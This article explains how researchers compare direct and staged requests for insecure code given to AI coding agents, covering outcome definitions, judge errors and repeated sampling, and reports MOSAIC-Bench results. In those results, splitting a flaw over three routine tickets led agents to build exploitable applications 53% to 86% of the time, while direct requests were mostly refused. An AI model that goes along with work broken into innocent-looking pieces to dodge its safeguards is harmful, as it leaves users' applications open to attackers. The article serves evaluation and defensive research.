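# Comparing direct and staged requests for insecure code: what matched tests show about refusal and secure coding

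## What do refusal, secure coding and vulnerable output mean in these tests?

Researchers compare direct and staged requests to test whether AI coding tools will produce insecure software. They pick a target, which is a specific flaw in a specific application, and ask a model for code that would contain it. A direct request puts the whole change into one prompt, while a staged request spreads the same change over a sequence of separate tasks. The comparison is matched if the same model receives both forms for the same targets and the researchers judge the results in the same way. Interpreting the results requires knowing what counts as a refusal, as secure code and as a vulnerable program, because researchers do not always use these terms the same way.

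### Agents, harnesses and flaws

A coding agent is a language model set up to read, edit and run code in a software project. The model only produces text. A program called the harness gives it instructions, tools and memory, and carries out the actions specified in that text. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known harnesses.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how the harness and the model work together. The harness combines the user's request with its own instructions and sends the resulting prompt to the model. The model returns either a final message to the user or a request to use a tool, such as running a command on the computer. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a final message. The main product is often a set of changed files, and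 the message is only a note about them.

A test has to look for refusals in the message and security flaws in the files. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* similarly distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. For example, an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. The guide also points out that a test of "an agent" always tests the model and harness together, so the score reflects both.

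MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines a vulnerability as a flaw that someone can exploit, harming the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. A weakness is the underlying condition that could lead to a vulnerability. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains a numbered catalogue of weaknesses called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). CWE-89 is SQL injection, where text from a visitor runs as a database command, and CWE-79 is cross-site scripting, where such text runs as code in another visitor's browser. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains that a CWE number identifies a type of mistake, while a CVE number identifies a single known vulnerability in a single product.

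MITRE reserves the word "class" for its more abstract CWE entries, such as uncontrolled resource consumption. Researchers who test coding agents use the word more loosely. *MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) counts 31 "CWE classes", meaning 31 standard categories of flaw. The looser sense is the useful one here.

Most vulnerabilities do nothing visible in ordinary use. *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image library whose GIF reader divided by zero if a file gave the image's width as zero. Every normal image opened correctly. According to *DualGauge* (2025), secure and vulnerable versions of a program typically behave identically on normal inputs, so both pass tests of whether the software works. A tester has to attack the program to find the flaw. An exploit test automatically runs an attack against the application and reports whether the flaw can be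 used.

Static analysis takes less work than testing with exploits, because a tool searches the code for known bad patterns without running it. Yu and colleagues applied both methods to 28,984 working programs, and the results conflicted for 36.8% of them. Static analysis missed 40% of the programs that their exploits had broken.

### Two kinds of test

*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews thirteen collections of prompts that ask for malicious code. It first distinguishes two kinds of test that the literature on "code security" often conflates.

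A refusal test measures whether a model declines a malicious request. It addresses the risk of deliberate misuse. In most of the thirteen collections reviewed, the prompts ask for harmful software, many of them openly, and the grader decides whether the model refused or complied. RMCBench, one of the thirteen, has 473 such prompts, and the overall refusal rate across eleven models was 28.71%.

A vulnerability test starts from an innocent request and measures whether the resulting code is exploitable. The concern is that a developer who wants a working feature will get a security hole along with it. For example, *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) gave 32 models 119 programming tasks, a hundred times each. The model sees a partly written file and a comment describing what the missing function should do. Nothing in the prompt asks for secure code.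 One set of tests checks whether the function works, and another runs it on an input designed to trigger a specific weakness.

The two kinds of test differ in disclosure, meaning how clearly a prompt reveals that the finished code will be insecure or harmful. An openly malicious prompt reveals this fully, while an ordinary feature request gives no sign of it, so a model has no obvious reason to decline the request.

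A matched comparison of direct and staged requests has to measure both refusal and secure coding. The direct request may reveal enough to provoke a refusal, while each task in the staged version looks like routine work. Testers need to grade both refusals and code on the same targets, because grading only refusals misses flawed code that the agent writes without objecting, and grading only code leaves out requests that produced no code. They can't combine a refusal rate from one collection with a vulnerability rate from another, since the prompts, flaws and graders all differ.

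### Four outcomes of a run

Each run, meaning one attempt by an agent at one target, can end in four ways.

- **Refused:** the agent declines and writes no code for the request.
- **Broken:** the agent writes code, but the application does not build, does not start or does not do what the request asked for.
- **Vulnerable:** the application runs and the exploit test succeeds.
- **Secure:** the application runs and the exploit test fails.

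An agent that objects and then writes the code anyway has not refused, and its code goes on to the tests like any other.

Yu and colleagues, for example, use ordinary requests as tasks, so they need no label for refusals, and they split "broken" into two labels. They put each program in a fresh container and count it as unbuildable if it does not build and start within five minutes, or as incorrect if it fails any functional test. They then attack the program, and the attack succeeds if it produces an effect they defined beforehand, such as an action the attacker had no permission to perform. A program that passes the functional tests is secure if it withstands the attack and "correct but exploitable" if it does not.

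A program that does nothing is very hard to exploit, so a test that doesn't check whether code works can count broken code as secure. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) found that between 37% and 60% of the outputs it studied did not function, and that the usual tools classed a disproportionate share of these as secure. SafeCoder, a method for making models write safer code, scored 54.6% on one static analyser, but 10.2% when the code had to both work and satisfy every analyser.

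A program that denies everyone access is a subtler case. It starts normally and blocks attackers, but it also blocks legitimate users. Yu and colleagues wrote a deny-all program for each of their 145 tasks to check that it failed the functional tests. They had to strengthen the tests for six tasks before every deny-all program failed.

How a test defines "broken" affects its other figures. Steinberg and Gal label runs vulnerable, secure or broken, and count refusals separately. They label a run broken only if the code cannot be applied, compiled or started, so an application that starts but lacks half of the requested feature can be counted as secure.

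### Why "secure" and "hardened" are different claims

"Secure" means that a particular exploit failed on a particular program. "Hardened" means that the agent built the requested feature and left out or repaired the flaw. Hardening is only one of several possible explanations for a failed attack, but people easily assume it because it is the most flattering one.

A program that resists one exploit may still be vulnerable to another. For each of 40 tasks, Yu and colleagues wrote three variants of the original attack, for instance with the malicious input in a different encoding. The variants broke 7.3% of the programs that had resisted the first version. The program may also contain another flaw that nobody tested for. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) notes that BaxBench, a widely used benchmark of server applications, runs only one to four security tests on each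 application and covers 13 types of weakness in total. The same study found two tasks in the DualGauge benchmark where the code never ran during the test. The grader, which could also read code, marked every security test on both tasks as passed.

In the opposite mismatch, the defence is present but the attack still works. In about 10% of the exploitable programs that Yu and colleagues collected, the code called the right safeguard and the exploit still worked. For one medical-records application, four of eighteen programs checked the user's permission only after processing the request, so someone skimming the code for a permission check would find one even though it ran too late.

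*SoK* (2026), a survey of research on secure code generation, treats whether the attack is blocked and whether the expected defence is present as separate measurements, and recommends reporting both. To call a run hardened, a tester needs evidence that the feature works, that the attack fails, and that it fails because something in the code addresses the flaw. An exploit test alone shows only that the attack fails. "Secure" is therefore a useful but narrow label, and a count of secure runs is best read as an upper limit on how many the agent hardened against that flaw.

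### Two models with the same score

The main result in most of these tests is the vulnerable rate, the share of all runs in which the exploit test succeeds. Papers often call it the attack success rate. As an example, two hypothetical models each receive the same 100 requests.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 100 |
| Refused | 90 | 0 |
| Answered with code | 10 | 100 |
| Vulnerable programs | 5 | 5 |
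| Vulnerable rate, all requests | 5% | 5% |
| Vulnerable rate, answered requests | 50% | 5% |

Judged by the headline figure, the models are equally safe. But Model A gets its 5% almost entirely by declining, and when it does write code, half of its programs are exploitable. Model B never declines and rarely writes the flaw. The arithmetic behind the headline figure is a product of two quantities:

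vulnerable rate = share of requests answered × share of answers that are vulnerable

For Model A that is 0.10 × 0.50, and for Model B it is 1.00 × 0.05, so both come to 0.05. The first factor measures refusal. The second comes closer to measuring secure coding, but broken programs lower it because they count as answers and cannot be exploited. If two of Model A's ten programs did not work, five of the eight working programs would be vulnerable, or 62.5%.

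Santos de Moura and colleagues report a figure of this last kind, the "conditional vulnerability rate", which is the insecure share of the code that passes its functional tests. If a model's code nearly always works, dividing by all attempts instead gives almost the same figure. For example, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote working code in 94% of all attempts and working but insecure code in 28% of all attempts, so about 30% of its working code was insecure.

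In another study, the conclusion depends on whether exploitable programs are counted as a share of all programs or only of those that work. Yu and colleagues compared several methods of choosing which parts of a project to show a model before it writes code. When the models saw only the file they had to complete, 44.3% of all programs worked but were exploitable. A retrieval method named ProCC-Multi raised that figure to 50.2%, but it also raised the share of working programs from 56.9% to 65.1%. Among working programs, roughly 78% were exploitable without the method and 77% with it, so the increase in exploitable programs came from the increase in working ones.

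Now suppose that someone rewords all 100 requests so that neither invented model refuses any of them. If nothing else changes, Model A produces 50 vulnerable programs and Model B still produces 5. The staged/direct gap, which is the vulnerable rate under staged requests minus the rate under direct ones, would be 45 percentage points for Model A and zero for Model B. But the assumption that nothing else changes may be wrong. The ten requests that Model A answered may have been unlike the ninety it refused, in which case the 50% rate would not apply to those ninety. And Model B may have avoided the flaw only because the direct requests described the whole feature at once.

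Some evidence suggests that both refusal and secure coding can change with the form of a request. Young and Moody describe MOCHA, a collection of conversations that split a malicious goal over several turns. One model's rejection rate was 54.1 points lower there than on single prompts. Rawal, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation*, used ordinary programming tasks, which give models little reason to refuse. GPT-5's share of correct and secure programs fell from 51.4% with one instruction to an average of 39.7% with three. Neither result comes from asking an agent to build the same flawed feature through both a direct and a staged request, so neither can show how the refusal and secure-coding scores would each change in that comparison.

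## What must be held equal for the comparison to be fair?

Researchers have published many scores for direct requests and a few for staged ones, so it would be cheap to take one of each and subtract. The trouble is that two studies rarely differ only in the form of the request. If study A used direct requests and study B used staged ones, the subtraction contains two parts:

staged score in B − direct score in A = (staged score in B − direct score in B) + (direct score in B − direct score in A)

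The first bracket is the gap between staged and direct requests. The second is the difference the two studies would show if both had used direct requests. Study B did not test direct requests, so the size of the second bracket is unknown, and it could easily be larger than the first.

### One name for many measurements

The second bracket can be large even between studies that give their figures the same name. Young and Moody reviewed thirteen collections of malicious-code prompts, all used to measure how often models refuse, and concluded that the refusal rates measure different things ("non-equivalent constructs"). The collections range from 100 to 12,662 prompts. Some teams wrote their prompts by hand, some had a language model generate them, and one started from malicious code found on GitHub.

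The mix of prompts alone can change a score. Some RMCBench prompts describe a program in words, and others supply existing code to work on. The eleven models tested refused 40.36% of the first kind and 11.52% of the second, for an overall rate of 28.71%. If three-quarters of the prompts had supplied existing code, the same refusal rates for each kind would have produced an overall rate of about 19%.

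Another collection, MalwareBench, consists of 320 handwritten requests and eleven disguised versions of each. Models refused an average of 60.93% of the plain requests and 39.92% of the disguised ones. CySecBench consists of prompts that a language model wrote about ten types of attack. Young and Moody point out that even if a model scored an 80% refusal rate on both MalwareBench and CySecBench, it might be turning down different kinds of request in each. They declined to average the rates across collections because they thought the result would be uninterpretable.

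Some collections also mix requests for a working program with requests for an explanation, such as how a keylogger (a program that secretly records typing) works. In unpublished tests by Young and Moody, thirteen coding models refused nearly all the requests for explanations but fewer of the matching requests for code, with a difference of 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points depending on the model. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) uses a panel of five language models to sort the prompts of eight collections into these two kinds, so later researchers can at least report them separately.

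All of these tests measure refusal, so their scores are even further removed from a staged score that counts successful exploits.

### Two conditions for comparing success rates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, asked when it makes sense to compare attack success rates. Their examples come from jailbreaking, where a tester rewords a harmful request or changes the model's settings to get an answer the model would normally refuse to give. Their argument applies equally to vulnerable rates, because these are also shares of tests that a procedure has marked as successful.

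In one example, researchers randomly assign patients to a standard treatment or a new one, and after three years 40% of the first group and 65% of the second are alive. The claim that the new treatment is better is about patients who were never in the trial, so the observed survival rates serve as estimates of the rates each treatment would produce in the wider population. Statisticians call an unknown quantity being estimated an estimand. The claim compares the two estimands, using the observed rates as evidence.

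Suppose the researchers had compared three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under the new one. Readers would dismiss the result, however many patients took part, because a larger trial would only measure the same meaningless difference more precisely.

Chouldechova and colleagues derive two conditions from this, which together are enough to make a comparison meaningful. Conceptual coherence requires that a difference between the two estimands would support the claim. The two-year and three-year survival rates fail this condition. Measurement validity requires that each observed rate measures its estimand. A trial that recorded patients as dead whenever they missed an appointment would lack measurement validity, even if it followed both groups for three years.

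For coding agents, the quantity to estimate might be the probability that one run by a given agent, on a given kind of target, ends with an exploitable application. A coherent comparison defines this quantity the same way for direct and staged requests and changes only the form of the request. The validity of the measurement then depends on the targets and on the tests that label each run.

The comparison can be fair even if the two conditions use different procedures. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of measuring toxic speech in Canada, where a tester needs one definition of toxicity but different prompts in English and French. Direct and staged requests also have to differ, since a direct request uses one prompt and a staged request uses several. Using identical procedures doesn't guarantee a valid comparison either. If a developer trains a new model on the questions in a public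 benchmark, the benchmark no longer measures the same thing for that model as it did for the old one.

One criticism of this framework, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes, is that it does not quantify how much evidence a flawed comparison loses. That is true of the two conditions in general, but researchers have measured or can calculate the effect of some specific mismatches.

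### What has to match

A matched comparison of direct and staged requests needs to hold seven things equal.

| What to match | What this means for direct and staged requests |
|---|---|
| Target | Both requests would produce the same flaw in the same application |
| Model version | The same release of the model answers both |
| Harness | The agent works with the same program, standing instructions and tools |
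| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort and time limits are the same |
| Attempts | Each target gets the same number of complete runs in each form |
| Counting rule | Refusals, broken programs and repeated runs count in the same way |
| Judge | The same test labels the results, and is equally accurate for both forms |

The target applications should match in difficulty as well as in type of flaw. Two applications can share a CWE number and still differ in difficulty, for instance if one is built on a framework that blocks the attack by default. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly criticize papers that compare a model's success rates across topics when nobody has checked that the prompts are equally hard. The prompts may be at a beginner's level on one topic and a graduate level on another.

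Some test items do not belong to the category they are supposed to represent. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that an earlier study had classed as violating OpenAI's rules on political activities. Answering would clearly have broken the rules for only one of them. Two were clearly allowed, and the other seven were borderline. A model could score badly on this set by being reasonably helpful. The equivalent mistake in a coding test would be to label a feature vulnerable when nobody could exploit it.

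The model version can change without the tester choosing it. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), an unofficial guide to OpenAI's coding tool, describes an automatic monitor that passed suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker hacking skills. If a direct request set off such a monitor and the staged tasks did not, two different models would have answered under one name. According to the guide, users see a notice when this happens, so testers can check for it.

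A vendor's safeguards can also stop a model from answering. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the company may temporarily revoke access to some models if an account's traffic looks suspicious, after which requests return an error. A test script could record that error as a refusal. Because the safeguard responds to the account's traffic, a batch of direct requests could also affect later staged runs on the same account. Testers should log these errors separately from refusals and keep account conditions the same for direct and staged requests.

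### How much the harness matters

Refusal tests often prompt a bare model, while staged tests of coding work usually run an agent in a harness. JAWS-Bench, one of the collections that Young and Moody reviewed, found that putting a model in an agent harness multiplied the attack success rate by about 1.6. If the direct score comes from a chat window and the staged score from an agent, part of any difference between them may therefore be due to the harness rather than the staging.

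Changing the agent harness can matter even more. *HarnessRisk* (2026) found that the same model's attack success rate could differ more than fourfold between harnesses. The ranking of models also changed, with GLM-5.2 the safest in a harness called Nanobot and MiniMax M3 the safest in two others. In tests of coding agents, *V³AST-Bench* (2026) found that the same task could end in harm under one harness but not another, and that these differences were more common with stronger models.

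The effect does not appear in every model, though. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models in five harnesses on compliance with banking rules, with 156 cases for each combination. One model, qwen3.8-flash-next, handled 93.6% of cases correctly when the harness included a reviewer, but 82.1% when it could reach the bank's policy only by searching. The choice of harness had no detectable effect on deepseek-v4.1-flash. The models' ranking changed between harnesses, but the confidence intervals of neighbouring models overlapped, so the paper treats these changes as a warning against relying on a single harness.

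*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that two of the three harness designs it tested changed safety scores by less than two percentage points on average. The third, map-reduce, lowered safety noticeably overall, but in one test of whether models flatter users, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points under it while Llama 4 gained 18.8. An average over models would have hidden most of this difference. Since nobody can tell beforehand whether an agent is sensitive to its harness, the safe course is to use the same harness for direct and staged requests.

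Steinberg and Gal compared direct and staged requests within each model, running the Claude models in Claude Code and the GPT models in Codex, with the default reasoning settings. Their figures can show how one agent's results change between the two kinds of request, but a difference between the Claude and GPT results could come from the coding tools as well as the models.

### Repeated attempts

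Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. If a test counts a target as broken when any attempt succeeds, the score rises with the number of attempts.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

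1 − (1 − p)^K

With a 1% chance per attempt, this gives:

| Attempts (K) | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 392 | 98% |

Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that their jailbreak succeeded on 89% of prompts against Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for an established rival. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the new method sampled eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, while the rival method got a single final response per prompt. Because the 89% estimates the chance of success in 392 tries and the 31% estimates the chance in one, the two figures don't show which method is more effective.

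Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the experiment with 49 responses per prompt at each temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. A single response succeeded about 20% of the time at nearly every temperature, but the chance of at least one success in 49 rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made a single response less likely to succeed on many prompts, but on others they raised its chance from practically zero to a small one, which adds up over 49 attempts.

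A tester can't work out a model's score with 49 attempts per prompt from its score with one attempt without knowing how the chance of complying varies between prompts. As an extreme example, suppose a model always complies with 20 out of 100 prompts and never with the other 80. It scores 20% with one attempt and 20% with 49. Another model has a 20% chance of complying with each of the 100 prompts on any attempt. It also scores 20% with one attempt, but nearly 100% with 49.

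Repeating a request unchanged can work about as well as an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered prompts to the chat version of Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and at least one response succeeded for 83% of the prompts. An earlier study of 17 jailbreaks had reported a success rate of 88% for the best of them on this model, and less than 60% for most. The two studies used different judges, so these figures are not strictly comparable. The result is also weak evidence about current coding agents, because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and a temperature of 2.0 is unusually high. Comparisons still need a baseline with the same number of attempts, because without one a tester may credit a clever rewording with successes that came from trying 50 times.

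In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) got a similar result at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8. They sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. Their strictest judge counted no successes with one response per request, but at least one success for half of the requests with 100 responses each. They recommend testing the unaltered request with the same number of responses as the attack, in addition to a single-response test.

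In a staged test, an attempt is a complete pass through the sequence. Three tasks that together build one feature count as one attempt, because testers run the exploit test only once, at the end. That attempt should be compared with one run of the direct request. Testers who restart a staged sequence after a failure and keep the best result must give the direct request the same number of attempts. If they change the wording in response to earlier failures, the attempts are no longer independent, and the formula is only approximate.

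### Rules for counting success

Two studies with identical runs can report different rates if they count differently. If a tester divided by all requests for one form and by answered requests for the other, the invented Model A would show rates of 5% and 50%, a 45-point gap caused only by the different denominators.

Published definitions of harm are often little help. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 papers on testing language models for harmful output. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Many of the rest borrowed a definition from earlier work or relied on the scoring program's classification.

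The threshold for success also matters. Wan and colleagues had a language model rate responses for harm on a scale from 1 to 5. When they counted scores of 3 and above as successes, the attack succeeded 4.6% of the time. When they counted only the maximum score, as some papers do, the same ratings gave a success rate of 1.3%.

### Errors by the judge

A judge, in this literature, is whatever decides if an attempt succeeded. It may be a person, a language model, a search for phrases such as "I can't help", or an exploit test. Judges make mistakes, and Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for their effect on a score when each prompt gets one attempt:

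expected rate = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of real failures that it marks as successes. The first term counts the successes marked correctly, and the second counts the failures marked as successes.

In their example, two systems both have a true success rate of 0.5, and the judge is right about 80% of the outputs of each. The expected scores are nevertheless 0.46 and 0.60. The error rates in this table follow from those figures:

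| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate (α) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| True positive rate (TPR) | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Share of correct verdicts | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected score | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The judge misses more successes than it wrongly counts for system A, and wrongly counts more than it misses for system B. As a result, B appears 14 points worse even though the systems are equally safe. Running more tests would not fix this, because a larger sample reduces only chance variation.

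By the same formula, if the judge has the same TPR and FPR for staged and direct requests, the expected measured gap between them is (TPR − FPR) times the true gap. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, a true gap of 50 points would appear as 40, and a true gap of zero would stay at zero. If the error rates differ between the two forms, the judge's errors can produce a gap where none exists or hide a real one.

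Judges sometimes make more errors on one model's responses than on another's. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often misread one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models. Wan and colleagues applied eight automatic judges to the same 520 responses from Llama 3 and got success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. The judge that gave the lowest rate rated Llama 3 as safer than Llama 2, while the judge that gave the highest rated it as less safe. A human annotator found little difference between the models. Most of the extra responses flagged by the judge with the highest rate were apparently refusals, many of them to requests about bombs or other weapons.

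Phrase-matching can fail even more badly. In one attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested, the tester translates a request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu, and translates the response back. Judging the responses only by refusal phrases gave this attack a success rate of 96.0%, but judging them by content gave 2.7%. For one model, 31 of 50 final responses neither refused nor helped, because they only translated the request back into English.

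An exploit test avoids these mistakes because it attacks the application instead of reading the agent's message. Steinberg and Gal used the same kind of test for both forms of request, but its error rates can still differ between the two. For example, the staged tasks might specify the exact web address of a new feature while the direct request leaves the choice to the agent. An attack program that tries only the specified address would then miss some vulnerable applications from the direct runs, and the gap would look larger than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each system and each method of attack. Here, that means checking samples of "vulnerable" and "secure" verdicts by hand, separately for direct and staged runs.

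### What matching cannot do

If all seven items match, none of them can explain a gap between the direct and staged results. But the two kinds of request still differ in more than the number of prompts. One may be longer or more detailed. The direct request may make it clearer that the finished code will be insecure. It also shows the agent the whole feature at once, whereas an agent working on a staged request may see one piece at a time and may not remember the earlier pieces. Any of these differences could cause the gap.

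A clinical trial has the same limitation if patients on a new drug also see a nurse every week and the others do not. Random assignment can show that the drug and the visits together improve survival, but not how much of the improvement came from the drug.

Nguyen and colleagues compared two jailbreaks on a model called Vicuna. One repeatedly rewrote the request and could collect up to 25 responses, while the other got a single response, and the rewriting method led 64% to 32%. When they limited both to five responses, the rewriting method trailed 16% to 66%. But to impose that limit they had also cut it from five parallel searches to one, so they could not say how much of the reversal came from having fewer responses. Separating the two causes would have taken another run that changed only one of them. Isolating the effect of any difference between a direct request and a staged one likewise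 takes a run that changes only that difference.

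## What did direct and staged requests produce on the same targets?

MOSAIC-Bench (Steinberg and Gal, released May 2026, revised September 2026) is the main published experiment that gives the same coding agents both direct and staged requests. Nine agents received staged requests for 199 targets and produced vulnerable code 53% to 86% of the time, depending on the agent. Four of the nine also received direct requests, and they produced vulnerable code in response to 0% to about 20% of those.

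### Three routine tasks per target

Many software companies assign work as tickets, each describing one task. The experiment assumes an attacker who can add tickets to the queue, such as a malicious employee or someone who has taken over a manager's account. The attacker never mentions a harmful purpose to the coding agent.

The 199 targets cover ten web applications in five programming languages. One application has 41 targets, while two that the researchers treat as pilots have three each. The targets are also spread unevenly across 31 CWE classes. Information exposure, where an application reveals data to someone who should not see it, accounts for 35 targets, and the twelve most common classes account for 133.

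Each target has exactly three tasks, so differences between targets can't come from the number of tasks. Each also has a reference solution, a script that makes the intended code changes one task at a time. The researchers ran the exploit on the reference solution after each task and kept a target only if the exploit failed after the first two tasks and succeeded after the third. This excludes any target whose flaw is complete before the last task. It would not exclude a target whose last task contained the whole flaw, so they separately rejected targets where a single task obviously contained it.

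The tasks also had to read as ordinary engineering work. To check their own judgement, Steinberg and Gal asked five outside reviewers with professional coding experience to flag anything suspicious in 21 of the targets. At least 80% of the ratings were "not suspicious". Automated code reviewers had missed these 21 targets most often, so these targets probably looked more innocent than the other 178.

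Of about 400 candidates, roughly half passed this process, so the rates describe a selected set and not engineering tickets in general.

### What happens in a staged run

The agent starts a fresh session for each task. In the first session, it receives the application and the first task and edits the code. The second and third sessions each start with the edited application and the next task, but no record of earlier conversations, so the agent can learn about earlier tasks only from the code. The researchers chose this setup because an agent working through a ticket queue normally doesn't see the next ticket while it handles the current one.

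The exploit test then runs on the finished application:

1. It installs the agent's code in a container, which is an isolated copy of the system the application needs.
2. It waits until the application responds.
3. It runs an attack program written for that target.
4. It records "vulnerable" if the attack has its intended effect, and "secure" if not.

The intended effect might be reading a private file or gaining extra privileges. No language model, human reviewer or static analyser contributes to the verdict.

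Seventeen targets test mass assignment, where a visitor can set attributes that the application should control itself. Their criterion is weaker because an attack counts as successful if the application stores the attributes the attacker chose, even if they don't yet grant the attacker anything. Steinberg and Gal point out that these attributes become dangerous once other code relies on them. Excluding all 17 targets wouldn't change the results much. Claude Opus 4.6, the agent with the lowest staged rate, produced 106 vulnerable applications. Even if all 17 were among them, its rate on the other 182 targets would still be 49%.

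### Staged results for nine agents

The experiment ran nine agents on 199 targets each, for a total of 1,791 staged runs. The agents refused twice, both times on the same target. The share of requests answered in the earlier formula was nearly 100%, so the staged rates depend almost entirely on the code the agents wrote.

| Agent | Inclusive rate | Strict rate | Vulnerable | Secure | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
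| GPT 5.3 | 85.9% | 85.9% | 171 | 28 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 68.7% | 70.1% | 136 | 58 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.8% | 70.4% | 131 | 55 | 13 |
| GLM-5 | 64.8% | 69.0% | 129 | 58 | 12 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 63.3% | 65.3% | 126 | 67 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.8% | 65.1% | 123 | 66 | 10 |
| GPT 5.4 | 61.8% | 61.8% | 123 | 76 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.8% | 58.8% | 117 | 82 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.3% | 53.3% | 106 | 93 | 0 |

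The two rates differ in how they treat broken builds:

strict rate = vulnerable ÷ (vulnerable + secure)

inclusive rate = vulnerable ÷ (vulnerable + secure + broken)

The strict rate excludes broken builds, which amounts to assuming that they would have been exploitable as often as the rest if they had worked. The inclusive rate, which is the vulnerable rate defined earlier, counts them as failed attacks, so it measures how often a staged request ends in an exploitable application.

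Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.4 show what the choice can do. Both produced 123 vulnerable applications from 199 targets, so their inclusive rates are identical. Gemini's strict rate is 3.3 points higher, purely because ten of its builds broke. Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Flash swap second and third place depending on the column. (Kimi's row adds up to 198 runs, one short, which changes its rates by less than half a point.)

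All 45 broken builds came from the five agents that ran in a harness called OpenCode, so the harness may have contributed as much as the models. The Claude and GPT models had none. The four agents that received both direct and staged requests have the same staged rate under either definition, so the choice of definition doesn't affect the comparison.

GPT 5.3 has the highest staged rate, more than 15 points above the next agent's. Fortune (2026) reported at its release on 5 February that it was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity capability, and OpenAI added automated monitoring and other safeguards because of the risk of cyberattacks. Such monitoring would detect little in routine development tasks. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) on 5 March, and GPT 5.4's staged rate is 24 points lower than GPT 5.3's. That comparison covers only two models,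 though, and Steinberg and Gal found that the ranking of all nine followed neither release date nor size.

### The same four agents under direct requests

For the direct condition, the researchers combined each target's three tasks into one prompt describing the full code change and how the application should behave afterwards. They present this prompt as an ordinary engineering ticket, although some of the refusals they print describe it as openly asking for a vulnerability.

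| Agent | Staged | Direct | Staged/direct gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 | 85.9% | 20.4% | 65.5 points |
| GPT 5.4 | 61.8% | 9.3% | 52.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.8% | 0% | 58.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.3% | 1.9% | 51.4 points |

Sonnet 4.6 had no failures on this test under direct requests, but it built 117 exploitable applications under staged requests.

The two Claude models refused between 78% and 89% of the direct requests, and one of the two GPT models refused 37%. According to Steinberg and Gal, the GPT models mostly responded by hardening their code, though a failed exploit alone doesn't prove that. Still, the gaps are similar for all four agents, between 51 and 66 points, so a large gap doesn't show whether an agent's good direct score came from refusing or from writing safer code.

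The direct requests may have covered only some of the 199 targets. None of the three non-zero direct rates corresponds to a whole number of vulnerable applications out of 199, but all three fit a total of 54 (1, 5 and 11 vulnerable applications) or a multiple of 54.

### Can the exploit test be trusted?

Even a gap this large could be an artefact if the exploit test made many mistakes, so Steinberg and Gal ran two checks. In the first, they took 100 "vulnerable" verdicts, reinstalled each application, repeated the attack and inspected the response by hand. The attack had achieved its effect in all 100 cases.

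The sample had 20 verdicts from each of five common CWE classes, which together contain 80 of the 199 targets. Three of these classes have only nine or ten targets, so their samples must include several agents' versions of the same target. If the 100 verdicts were independent, finding no errors would be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3%. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, particularly for the 26 classes the check left out. But false alarms would have to be far more common than that to explain staged rates above 50%.

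The second check tested whether traces of one run might have affected another, since the researchers had saved time by running many tests in parallel and reusing containers. On one application, they compared the verdicts from eight parallel workers with those from a single worker handling the same targets and agents in sequence. All 156 verdicts matched. This suggests that both passes tested the same code, because at least a few verdicts would probably have changed if the agents had written it afresh. The check is good evidence that running tests in parallel didn't affect the verdicts on that application, but it doesn't show much about how an agent's results vary between attempts.

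Neither check looks for vulnerable applications that the test labelled "secure". Steinberg and Gal argue that the design limits such misses, because every attack program works on the reference solution for its target. But an agent may build the feature differently, so missed flaws could still inflate the gap as described earlier.

In the published figures, the Claude models refused at least 78% of the direct requests, so they can have produced vulnerable code for at most 22% of them, however many flaws the test missed. That is far below the rates of 53.3% and 58.8% for staged requests.

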